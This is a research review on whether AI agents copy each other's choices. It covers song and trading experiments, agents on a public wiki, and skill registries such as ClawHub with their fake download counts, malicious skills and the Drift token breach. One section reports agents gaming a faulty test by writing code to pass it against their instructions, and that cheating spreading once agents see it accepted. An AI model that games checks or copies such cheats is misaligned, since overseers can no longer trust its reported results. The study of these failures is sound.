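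People who fear arbitrary winners doubt that the advantage is large. Copying each other's decisions about a bad agent reduced the average share of firms adopting it only from 30% to 25%. If each adoption counts as a failure, that reduction justifies the common choice only when simultaneous failures are less than 1.2 times as harmful as isolated ones. In the bug-finding example, by contrast, a common agent reduced failures tenfold. People who think popularity is self-correcting can argue that a popular agent moves closer to the bug-finding example as users report problems and developers fix them.

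Individual adopters have little reason to do this calculation, because much of the extra harm falls on others. A firm choosing for itself compares q with p and largely ignores m, so firms may standardise even when it is bad for them collectively. But the formula assumes that separate agents fail independently. If rival models already make many of the same mistakes, abandoning a common agent would lose its benefits and leave much of the risk of simultaneous failure.

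## Whether AI agents copy each other more than people do

In most of the experiments with people, popular mistakes faded because enough people went against the crowd. AI agents, which increasingly choose skills and tools themselves, may not do the same. *Toollery* (Tian and Guan, 2026) describes agents with access to hundreds or tens of thousands of skills and tools. Putting them all in the prompt is slow and expensive and makes the model's choice less reliable, so Tian and Guan's software first cuts the list to a few candidates. An agent may then have little information about each one beyond a short description and perhaps a score. If agents give popularity more weight than people do, a flawed skill could keep a lead among agents that it would lose among people.

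The evidence so far is mixed. Agents copied much more than people did when choosing songs, but less than people did when trading a simulated asset.

### Music Lab with AI agents

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab song experiment with 168,480 agents built from 13 models. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. All the influence worlds showed how many recommendations each song already had. Half of them listed the songs in shuffled order, and the other half sorted them by number of recommendations.

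The 48 songs were new, so no model could have learned during training which ones were popular. Each agent saw the titles, chose four, read their lyrics and then recommended as many of the four as it liked. Every recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw. To vary the agents' tastes, the prompt gave each one an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres.

To measure how far copying moved the results, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p_i is song i's share of recommendations in an influence world and q_i is its share in the independent world, the divergence is

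D = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i).

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are the same, and it grows disproportionately as they move apart. If independent agents split evenly between two songs, a 60–40 split in the influence world gives a divergence of 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37, using natural logarithms. Hashemi and colleagues added half a recommendation to every song's count because otherwise a song with no independent recommendations could make the divergence infinite.

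Across the 13 models, the average divergence in the sorted worlds was 1.19. Divergence would reach that level if a group of songs that received only 30% of the recommendations made independently received all the recommendations instead, in the same proportions as before. The average was about four times the figure for people in the original experiment in the sorted worlds, and about nine times the human figure in the shuffled worlds.

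Individual models differed widely. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged much less than the others. GPT-5 came close to the human figure in the sorted worlds, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Outcomes also varied more from world to world with models than with people, though GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people in the sorted worlds.

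The difference also shows in what best predicted a song's eventual popularity. For the sorted worlds, the table gives correlations on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Match with independent choices | Match between first 30 choosers and later ones |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.69 | 0.88 |
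| Average of eight other models | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents' choices in effect determined which options won among the other 690. The high correlations between early and late choices for GPT-5 and Claude are less worrying, because agents that already agree with each other would produce them without any copying.

Stronger models were generally less susceptible. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its divergence was −0.85 in the sorted worlds and −0.55 in the shuffled ones. With only 13 models, it is hard to tell whether this comes from general ability, from reasoning before answering or from some other difference in training.

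However, stronger models did not reliably correct their mistakes. People's choices had moved towards the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds, but agents' choices moved towards it in some worlds and away from it in others, with an average change close to zero in the sorted worlds. This is less of a concern for a model like GPT-5, which stayed fairly close to its independent ranking, than for the models that moved furthest from theirs. A slow recovery may also take more than 720 agents to show.

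When each agent read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence in the sorted worlds fell from 1.19 to 0.75. An agent that examines only the top few search results may therefore copy more than one that examines a dozen.

### How far the song results can be trusted

The comparison with people is rough. The people in Music Lab listened to recordings and chose how many to play and which to download, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues did not run their experiment with people, so some of the gap may come from the task. An agent that must pick four songs by title has little reason to ignore the only other information on the page.

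People tend to start at the top of a list, but most models chose about evenly from all positions. Some of the apparent human copying in the sorted worlds probably comes from this habit, so the true gap in copying between models and people may be larger than the results suggest.

Each world also contained only one model, while users of a real registry run many. Newer models are more capable than all 13, and if herding continues to fall as ability rises, they should herd less on a task this simple.

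But agents that copy less may still concentrate on the same products. In the independent worlds, where agents saw no counts, their recommendations had an average Gini coefficient of 0.45, compared with about 0.2 for people. For the reasoning models it was 0.53. Visible, sorted counts raised the coefficient by 0.19 for the reasoning models, by 0.31 for people and by 0.44 for the other models. So the reasoning models copied the least but already agreed more before they saw any counts. If the same happens with skills, stronger agents could crowd onto one product even if the registry hides its download counts.

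### Agents on a public wiki

Agents also appear to copy each other outside the laboratory. In June 2026, AI agents taking a timed OpenAI test used a small public wiki to leave each other notes about the questions and answers. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the test's tasks. A typical username was active for about two hours, and the agents remembered nothing afterwards. The wiki's records show what each agent wrote and what it could have seen before writing.

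A newcomer could find pages through a list of the latest edits. De Marzo and colleagues looked at the last 100 lines of that list and found that agents joining an existing page copied "in proportion". If a page had a fifth of the lines, about a fifth of these agents chose it.

A page's visibility at that moment mattered more than how many agents had used it in total. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, a page with ten recent lines was about eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as a page with one. Among pages with similar numbers of recent lines, having a few past writers roughly doubled the chance, but going from a few to fifty made no further difference.

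De Marzo and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a simple model. Each time an agent needs a new page, it creates one with probability 0.26, the rate in the real data. Otherwise it picks one of the last 100 lines of the list at random and writes on that page. Writing puts the page back at the top of the list, which makes it more likely to be picked again. In the model, 8.4% of pages attract at least ten writers and 0.5% at least 40, compared with 9.7% and 0.7% in the real data. A few pages can therefore become very popular even if no agent judges any page to be better than another.

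This doesn't prove that the agents chose pages by copying. OpenAI's system gave many agents the same task at about the same time, and each agent had good reason to write on the page for its own task. If a fifth of the active agents had the same task, that task's page would get about a fifth of the recent edits and about a fifth of the newcomers, even if the agents paid no attention to each other. The wiki also had no counter showing how many agents had used a page, so the results can't show whether agents would ignore a large download count beside a skill.

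The agents' usernames followed a similar pattern. Agents built their names from pieces such as "Research", "Helper" and "Scout", and the last 30 names predicted a newcomer's name far better than the 30 before those. In a second model, each piece has a 93% chance of being copied from a recent name and a 7% chance of being newly invented. This model matches how often the pieces appeared, but De Marzo and colleagues chose the 7% partly to match the count of the most common piece, so the close match on that count is not independent evidence.

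### How strongly the agents followed each other's wording

The agents' wording is better evidence of copying, because it is less tied to the task. De Marzo and colleagues examined 17 cases in which two forms competed, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. If ρ is form A's share of the uses already on the page, their model gives the chance that the next agent uses A as

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ.

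μ_A and μ_B are the chances that an agent uses A or B out of habit, whatever is on the page. Their sum averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typing habits such as capital letters. The page therefore had a weight of about 91% for coined terms and 72% for typing habits.

This rule has the same form as van de Rijt's example, in which people gave equal weight to the crowd and their own taste. The agents gave the crowd much more weight. Suppose half of agents would use a coined term out of habit, but it has 90% of the uses on a page. The next agent uses it 86% of the time. For a typing habit, the next agent follows the majority 79% of the time. Both figures are below 90%, so the lead shrinks slowly and does not meet the condition for lock-in. If agents had no habits at all, the next agent would use the term exactly 90% of the time, and the lead would not tend to shrink.

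A newly published skill may be more like a coined term than a typing habit, because the model has no earlier preference for it. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can steer later agents without access to the models. However, agents lose nothing by adopting another agent's name for a round of a test, whereas a bad skill can make them fail.

Agents may respond to the number of others who have made a choice as well as the proportion. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decided whether to share a social media post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but shared one far more often when 20 of its 100 contacts had, even though the proportion was 20% in both cases. Like the people in Frey and van de Rijt's experiment, agents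 may give a larger crowd more weight, which would make a large early lead harder to erase than the proportional rule implies.

### Why agents herded less in a trading experiment

Hansen and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, found almost the opposite of the song results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), they repeated an earlier experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four language models.

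Eight traders deal in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader can get a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and everyone sees the earlier trades and the current price. Before each trade, every trader states what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A computer then picks one trader and carries out that trader's decision. A trader who would buy after either signal, or sell after either signal, is ignoring their private signal.

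In one version, the price takes full account of earlier trades, so following the private signal is always best. In another, the price reacts too slowly, so it sometimes pays to follow the crowd. An update by Hansen and Lee (2026), under the same title, separates the professionals' herding from their trades against the crowd:

| Share of decisions | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full price adjustment: followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
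| Full price adjustment: herded | 5% | 0% |
| Slow price adjustment: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Slow price adjustment: herded | 6% | 0% |

The professionals did not herd much either. In many of their other decisions, they stayed out of the market or traded against the crowd. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI agents stick to their own signal than that people herd.

Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price never moved, which is close to the 1992 cascade model. The agents followed their own signal in more than 99% of decisions, even though copying would have been the better choice in 38% of them. In the urn experiments, people copied 60% of the time when copying was better. By this test, AI agents would hardly ever start an information cascade.

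The agents' explanations suggest that, in most cases, they left the earlier trades out of the calculation rather than wisely resisting the crowd. In one example from the update, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would sell. With the earlier trades included, the asset was worth 83 on average even after a bad signal, so the right decision was to buy.

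This independence was also easy to weaken. When Hansen and Lee added a line to the prompt telling the agents when it was best to follow the herd, herding under slow price adjustment rose from zero to 47% of decisions. Three of the four models herded often, and the fourth, Nova Pro, never did. A company could cause the same change by tuning its agents to maximize profit.

Agents can also make the same mistake without imitating each other. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, apparently because people usually associate green with good news. Every instance of the model had this fault, so they all failed together.

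### What could reconcile the results

The song and trading experiments differed in several ways that could affect copying:

| | Songs | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Titles, then lyrics of four songs | A signal with a stated accuracy of 70% |
| Other agents' choices | A count beside each option | A list of trades that the agent must interpret |
| Right answer | None | Buying or selling has a calculable value |
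| Cost of joining the crowd | None | The price usually moves against latecomers |
| Number of options | 48 | Buy, sell or do nothing |

Agents may rely on whatever information the prompt makes easiest to use, which would explain both results. That information was the count in the song experiment and the signal in the trading experiment, where the prompt included the signal's exact accuracy and a question about what the agent would do after each colour. Using the earlier trades required a harder calculation, which most models skipped. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the prompt while keeping the task the same.

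Choosing a skill from a registry is more like choosing a song than like trading. There are many options, the descriptions are vague, the download count is easy to read, and a popular skill doesn't cost more. It would be more like trading if agents could run a test of known accuracy on each skill before installing it. Agents might then copy less than people do and give too little weight to other users' experience.

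### When agents copy a fault

Copying a song or a word does no harm in itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid, in this case reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The study covers 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, most of them based on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

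Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer.

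Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code and see which code the system had accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. When the record showed just one, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. The 44% starting point is much higher than 7% largely because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which led many agents to cheat before they had anyone to copy.

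Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But this ranking may not hold on other tasks, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

Agents may have copied accepted cheats because acceptance suggested that cheating was allowed, or because the cheats showed them how to do it. Vaid separated these reasons by showing agents the same code with different labels. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents still cheated after seeing them. Approval encouraged copying, but many agents used the method even after the system had rejected it.

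This is only partly herding, because an agent that sees a working cheat learns something useful about how to pass the test and isn't simply trusting the crowd over its own information. It is still a safety problem, since one agent's bad solution can spread to many others even if a reviewer catches it.

Vaid also tested whether a cheat could spread through a larger group. In each of 12 networks of 256 agents, one planted agent always cheated, and every agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the round after the cheat appeared and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

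Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one. In the networks, warnings kept cheating at 12% after three rounds. A warning about a harmful skill might similarly have little effect if the registry has already marked it as approved.

Vaid's experiments do not show that agents copy faults more than people do, because no people took part. The experiments also used only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They do show that testing agents one at a time can miss a serious problem. A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and would not have learned that one accepted cheat could raise this above 90%. The model is also newer than GPT-5, which resisted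 song counts fairly well, so progress in general ability may not be enough to stop agents from copying faults.

### An experiment on real tool choice

None of these experiments had agents choose real tools while seeing how many others had chosen them. In the closest one, *Advertising to Agents*, Haochuan Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models a request and two tool descriptions, and made them pick one tool. Calling a tool popular among agent developers raised its share of picks by 16 to 18 percentage points. Calling it world-class had a larger effect, raising its share by 31 to 39 points. (Haochuan Wang did not write the slides on AI and information cascades.)

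The order of the list had a larger effect. When the two descriptions were identical, the models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second in an exploratory test. Most models in the song experiment had shown little preference for any position, perhaps because the titles gave them something to choose by. Wang's results support this explanation, since order stopped affecting the smaller model's choice when one tool clearly did not cover the place or language in the request.

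Wang used a written claim of popularity instead of a real count, and one agent's choice did not affect what the next one saw. A decisive experiment would show each agent a real count of earlier agents' choices and include an independent measure of which tools are better. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), which tests 232 skills on 87 tasks, offers a starting point for that measure. Earlier evaluations it cites found that skills can raise an agent's success rate, leave it unchanged or lower it.

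Researchers could build a small registry from such skills and run many copies of it, as in Music Lab. Some copies would show no counts, some would show counts but list the skills in random order, and some would sort the skills by count. Others would sort by count but hide the numbers, to separate the effect of position from that of popularity. The agents in some copies would all run the same model, while other copies would have a mixture of models. People would have to make the same choices from the same pages, with the same chance to try a skill first.

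Researchers should mainly measure how often the next chooser picks a worse skill at different levels of popularity, which would show whether new choosers pick it often enough to preserve its lead. Estimating each percentage to within five points takes about 400 choices, so six levels of popularity would take about 2,400 choices per model and the same number from people. Researchers should also vary the total number of installations, since agents may respond to that number as well as to a skill's share of it.

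Some of the skills should contain a harmless stand-in for a security flaw, such as sending a dummy password to a server the researchers control. The flaw should not affect how well the skill does its job. This would show whether agents that inspect a skill's instructions find the flaw more often than people do, and whether agents still inspect the instructions when the count is high.

If agents kept favoring worse skills that people abandoned, that would be strong evidence that agents make popular mistakes last longer. If agents mostly chose the same skill even when no counts were shown, copying would not be the main problem. A registry could then check the result with real users by randomly varying the counts it displays, as Shen and colleagues did by adding stars and downloads to software packages. It would also need to record whether a person or an agent installed each skill.

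## What agent marketplaces show about popularity and shared flaws

Agent registries record millions of choices among real skills. These records are messier than experimental data, but they include real malware and real users. They are relevant to three questions: whether apparent popularity leads people to install a skill, whether use is concentrated on a few skills, and whether popular skills have more or fewer flaws than the rest.

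### Two tests with fake download counts

In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly tested his warning about ClawHub's download counts. He published a harmless skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, and used a weakness in the registry to push its count above 4,000. Developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment, according to The Stack. When they ran it, they saw a pop-up message that they had just been hacked, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. *The #1 Downloaded ClawdBot Skill Was a Backdoor*, a second-hand account by a blogger named Lier, puts the number of real installs at 16 in eight hours. If that figure is right, O'Reilly gained about one real install for every 250 fake downloads.

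*Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a larger test in March. Silverfort published a skill that connects an agent to Outlook email and calendars, then used a different weakness to inflate the skill's download count, which took it to the top of its category. Over six days the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities and at several public companies, and each time it sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain. ClawHub's developers fixed the weakness within a day of hearing about it.

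The 3,900 figure is a count of runs, and one user can produce many. An agent that checked its owner's calendar every hour would run the skill 144 times in six days, so 27 such agents could account for the total. The spread over 50 cities suggests more users than that, but probably far fewer than 3,900.

Neither test compared its skill with a similar one that had no fake downloads, so neither measured the effect of the download count. A working Outlook skill might have found some users anyway. The fake downloads also moved Silverfort's skill up the page, so its test can't separate the effect of the count from the effect of the position. Silverfort sells security products, and its article promotes a plugin for checking skills.

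Fake popularity probably did bring in users on ClawHub. The marketplace had about 33,000 listings in March, and few people would have scrolled down to a new skill with no downloads. Shen and colleagues detected no such effect when they faked downloads of Python packages, but their fake downloads would rarely have taken a package to the top of a list.

Silverfort also asked its own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for managing email and calendars. The agent picked the test skill and explained that it had the highest score. The search results listed each skill's name, a short summary and a score that combined how well the text matched the request with the number of downloads. The score looks like a measure of relevance, so an agent can favor popular skills without recognizing that it is doing so. This was a single choice, though, and a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its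 choice.

### How concentrated use is

Downloads on ClawHub are only moderately concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.528 as calculated by Xiong and Zhang. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) gives a figure above 0.90 for Apple's App Store, where the top 1% of publishers take about 70% of downloads. The top 1% of skills on ClawHub take 21%. Part of this gap may be because one publisher can own many apps.

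Downloads may also be a poor measure of how much people use a skill. The median ClawHub skill has 515 downloads, but fewer than 2% of skills have any comments. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied another registry, Skills.sh, which records skills when people install them with its command-line tool. Only 755 of the 62,219 skills they examined there had more than 1,000 installs.

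This may be because automated programs download ClawHub's whole catalogue to copy or scan it. If 300 of each skill's downloads came from such programs, the top 1% of skills would have about 31% of the other downloads, and the top 10% would have 64% instead of 47%. ClawHub also counts installs, but Xiong and Zhang didn't use that count in their analysis because it misses some installs.

Use also differs by type of skill. In *Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of skills for Anthropic's Claude, web search skills averaged 1,268 downloads, though they made up only 1.4% of listings. Code generation skills averaged 235 and skills for managing local files averaged 42. But a single very popular skill can raise its category's average, so these figures don't show whether users share one web search skill or are spread across dozens.

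There is better evidence that publishing is concentrated. According to *@skills* (2026), 15 code repositories held 51% of the 56,245 skills it examined, an average of about 1,900 each. Someone who broke into one of these repositories could alter many skills at once, although many of those skills may have few users. Amazon's cloud business, Google and other large companies also publish official skills in a format that works with many agents, so a flaw in one of these skills could affect users of competing agents.

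### Copied skills and prompts

Many listings contain nearly the same text, though download charts count each one as a separate product. For *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a program that compares two skills' descriptions, instructions and code to estimate whether one is a version of the other. Of 137,470 skills, 66.8% had at least one near-copy under a strict threshold. Exact duplicates made up 14.6%. In 95% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors.

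Use may therefore be more concentrated than the charts show. If three near-identical skills have 1,000 downloads each, a flaw in their shared text affects up to 3,000 users, even though none of the three looks especially popular.

Similar text doesn't prove that anyone copied. Two authors may write much the same instructions for the same job, or ask the same model to write them. Near-copies also don't always share the same flaws. Zhu and colleagues searched for code that matters for security, such as passwords written into a file, and found it in 938 skills. Among pairs made up of one of these skills and a near-copy, only 16% had the same kind of code in both skills. The figure was 12% for passwords and 48% for commands that give somebody remote control of a machine. Many of the 938 skills teach security testing, so they may contain such code for a good reason.

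A registry that removes one bad skill can easily miss similar ones. One skill with remote-control commands had 22 near-copies, nearly all by other authors, and eight of the copies contained the same kind of command.

Copying is also common in prompts for coding agents. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, reads standing instructions from "rules" files that developers keep with their projects. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found that 28.7% of the lines in such files were exact duplicates, some from a public collection of templates. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that developers never changed 67.3% of older-format files after creating them.

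A mistake in a popular template could therefore stay in many projects long after the template's author corrected it. The risk is plausible, but there seems to be no documented case of a harmful line spreading through copied rules files.

### Whether popular skills are safer

Popular skills are hard to compare with the rest because nobody agrees on how many skills are flawed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. About half of these had only minor problems, such as relying on other software without specifying the version. Serious warning signs, such as deliberately obscured code, appeared in 5.2% of all skills. Human reviewers found clear evidence of malice in 23 of the 87 skills that looked most dangerous.

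Holzbauer and colleagues argue that scanners flag far too many skills as malicious. The scanners they compared flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. They checked whether each of 2,887 flagged skills made sense as part of the software project it came from. A skill that reads server passwords, for example, looks alarming on its own but less so inside a server administration tool. Only 15 of the skills, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

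That result is about malice and doesn't rule out honest mistakes. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill, and the check covered only part of each project. It left out ClawHub's skills because they had no surrounding project to examine.

Scanners also miss things. Xiong and Zhang drew a sample of 180 ClawHub skills from a pool of 276 and had two people review them without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The results imply that about 24% of the skills in that pool that no scanner had flagged still deserved a closer look.

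These measurements are too unreliable for small differences between popular and unpopular skills to mean much. Liu and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars and in 46.1% of skills from less popular ones. They suggest that public scrutiny offers some protection. Both rates are above the overall 26.1%, apparently because they come from a smaller sample chosen to include more skills with rare flaws.

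The Skills.sh figures are less encouraging. Scanners flagged 16.2% of skills with more than 1,000 installs, compared with 19.3% of all skills. But they flagged 21.4% of skills from repositories with more than 1,000 stars.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful comparison because the researchers sampled skills by popularity and measured malice separately from risk. They examined 6,309 listings from the registries ClawHub and skillsmp, and ran nearly all of them in an isolated test environment. They counted a skill as risky if it could expose the user to harm, for instance by combining access to private data with a way to send it out, even if the skill's author meant well.

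| Registry and popularity | Signs of malice | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| skillsmp, fewest stars | 5.8% | 35.5% |
| skillsmp, middle | 7.4% | 38.0% |
| skillsmp, most stars | 6.6% | 42.6% |
| ClawHub, fewest downloads | 4.6% | 62.4% |
| ClawHub, middle | 2.9% | 68.5% |
| ClawHub, most downloads | 2.0% | 69.6% |

On skillsmp, skills with more stars are neither more nor less likely to show signs of malice. On ClawHub, the most downloaded skills show such signs less often than the least downloaded ones. Risk rises with popularity on both registries, probably because useful skills tend to do more. A popular ClawHub skill may therefore be less likely to come from an attacker but able to do more harm if it goes wrong.

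However, Pandey and colleagues left out the most popular skills because those already get the most scrutiny. The table therefore has no data on the skills that matter most for correlated failure.

Removals could also make popular skills look safer than they were. If a registry deletes popular malware first, a later survey will find less malware among popular skills, even though many people installed it while it was available. Xiong and Zhang found a possible sign of this among the 31,031 skills created by 20 March and still listed in June, 465 of which had disappeared by mid-July. When a skill that disappeared was compared with one that stayed, the one that disappeared had more downloads about 68% of the time. But nobody knows why these skills disappeared, and the pattern reversed when newer skills were included.

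Users' warnings don't seem to provide much protection either. In June, about 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment, and the site had stopped displaying the text of comments, so users who found a problem could no longer use them to warn others.

Skills can share a flaw regardless of their popularity if they rely on the same software. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that relied on other software, 99% did not pin at least one component to a specific version. An attacker who took over a widely used component could affect all the skills that use it by publishing a new release. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories, which an outsider could have taken over. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads, but the median was 25.

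### Malware among the most downloaded skills

Attackers began publishing malware on ClawHub within days of O'Reilly's test. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) identified 386 malicious skills in late January and early February. Most posed as tools for cryptocurrency traders and tricked users into installing software that stole passwords and wallet keys. One account published 354 of them. Its skills had almost 7,000 downloads in total, and some were among the most downloaded on the site.

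The security company Snyk (2026) found a malicious skill on the ClawHub registry that was named "clawhub", after the registry, and had 7,743 downloads. ClawHub removed it on 3 February, but the attacker published a renamed version the same day.

These cases show that a malicious skill can reach the top of a registry, but not that its popularity attracted the victims. The attackers may have faked some of the downloads, which O'Reilly had just shown was easy to do. They also relied on flooding the catalogue. The main account published at least 31 versions of one fake updating tool, which together had just over 500 downloads, or about 16 each. A user searching for such a tool could have found one of them without considering its popularity.

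Counts of malicious skills also vary widely between audits. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* reports 341 among all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, or 12%. The audit in *ClawdPwned* found 49 in a catalogue of similar size, or 2%. Different dates and definitions may explain much of the gap. In Koi's count, 335 of the 341 appeared to belong to a single campaign, so one attacker can be behind hundreds of listings.

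ClawHub added automated scanning after these campaigns, but Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills still available between February and May. One of them recommended banks and brokers through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the recommendations from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change the advice given by every agent with the skill at once, without an update.

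Another skill instructed agents to pool their cryptocurrency in the operator's account. The operator would buy a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, then sell after outside buyers had mistaken the agents' activity for real demand. Both skills gave one person a way to make many agents act together. It is unclear how many agents had installed either one.

### One integration that exposed hundreds of firms

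The clearest case of a shared agent product harming many firms at once involved Drift, a product of the company Salesloft, rather than a public registry. Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. For this connection, Drift held an access token for each business, a stored key that lets one service into another without a password.

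Attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy data from businesses' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which investigated the thefts, said that more than 700 organisations might be affected. The victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, so good security on the customer's side was not enough to prevent the thefts. The attackers also searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems, which could have let them break into those systems too.

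Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, which closed the route into every customer's account at once. Because the customers shared a supplier, one fix could cover them all, as with a software patch, but it came after the attackers had taken the data.

The Drift breach confirms that one weakness in a popular agent product can expose hundreds of firms within days. The common weakness was that one supplier held the access credentials for all its customers. The language model behind the chat agent did not cause the breach, so using a variety of models would not have helped. There is no evidence that firms had chosen Drift by copying each other, and a firm that chose it after carefully comparing every rival product would have been just as exposed.

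### Whether firms adopt agents because their peers do

There is some evidence that firms invest in AI because other firms do. In *Innovation without Borders?* (2026), Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran a field experiment with firms in 12 European Union countries. When a firm expected the share of domestic peers investing in AI to be one percentage point higher, its own expected AI investment rate rose by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign peers had no significant effect.

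Competition alone does not explain this well, because foreign firms made no difference even when they competed for the same customers on equal terms, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Perhaps managers learn more from firms that share their laws, language and labour market, which would be closer to social proof.

In an earlier experiment reported by Cullen, telling firms how many competitors used advanced technologies increased their plans to adopt robotics but had no significant effect on their plans to adopt AI. Both experiments measured plans rather than actual adoption, and both asked about AI in general. Even if every firm in a country invested in AI, the firms could still be using hundreds of different agents.

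Evidence about a specific agent comes from one company, Microsoft, which rolled out command-line coding agents to tens of thousands of its engineers. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) reports that an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager used it. An engineer who would otherwise have had a 10% chance of trying it would then have a chance of about 26%. However, engineers in the same part of a company often do similar work, so some may have found the tool useful for the same reasons.

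Whether engineers kept using Copilot CLI depended more on how well it suited their work. This supports the self-correction view, at least for faults that users notice.

In a survey of chief executives covered by APMdigest's *CEOs Double Down AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles*, 64% said that fear of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. That fear could make a firm buy an agent sooner without making it choose the same agent as its rivals. There seems to be no published study of whether firms choose a particular agent because other firms have chosen it.

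### What install data would settle the question

To find out whether popularity causes installs, researchers need to know what each adopter saw. A registry would have to record which skills appeared in a search, their order and counts, and whether the adopter installed one. If ClawHub corrected the fake count from Silverfort's test at a known time, it might already be able to learn something by comparing the skill's daily installs before and after the correction with those of similar skills.

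Download totals don't show which skills run together on the same OpenClaw instances, so they can't be used to measure concentration. Suppose two flawed skills each run on 10% of instances. The share of instances exposed is 10% if the same instances run both skills, and 20% if no instance runs both. To measure this overlap, researchers would need anonymous lists of the skills active on each instance, with near-copies grouped together.

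Measuring flaws would take more human work, but it is feasible. The top 1% of ClawHub is only about 650 skills. People could read all of them, along with 650 chosen at random from the rest, without seeing the download counts. Liu and colleagues' reviewers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill, so one reader would need 325 to 650 hours. Samples of this size would probably reveal a difference in flaw rates as large as 5% versus 2%. They should include skills that the registry has removed, since otherwise the worst popular skills would be missing.

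If the most popular skills had as many serious flaws as the rest, their popularity would expose more people to the same flaws without making anyone safer. If they had far fewer, the shared risk might be worth taking.

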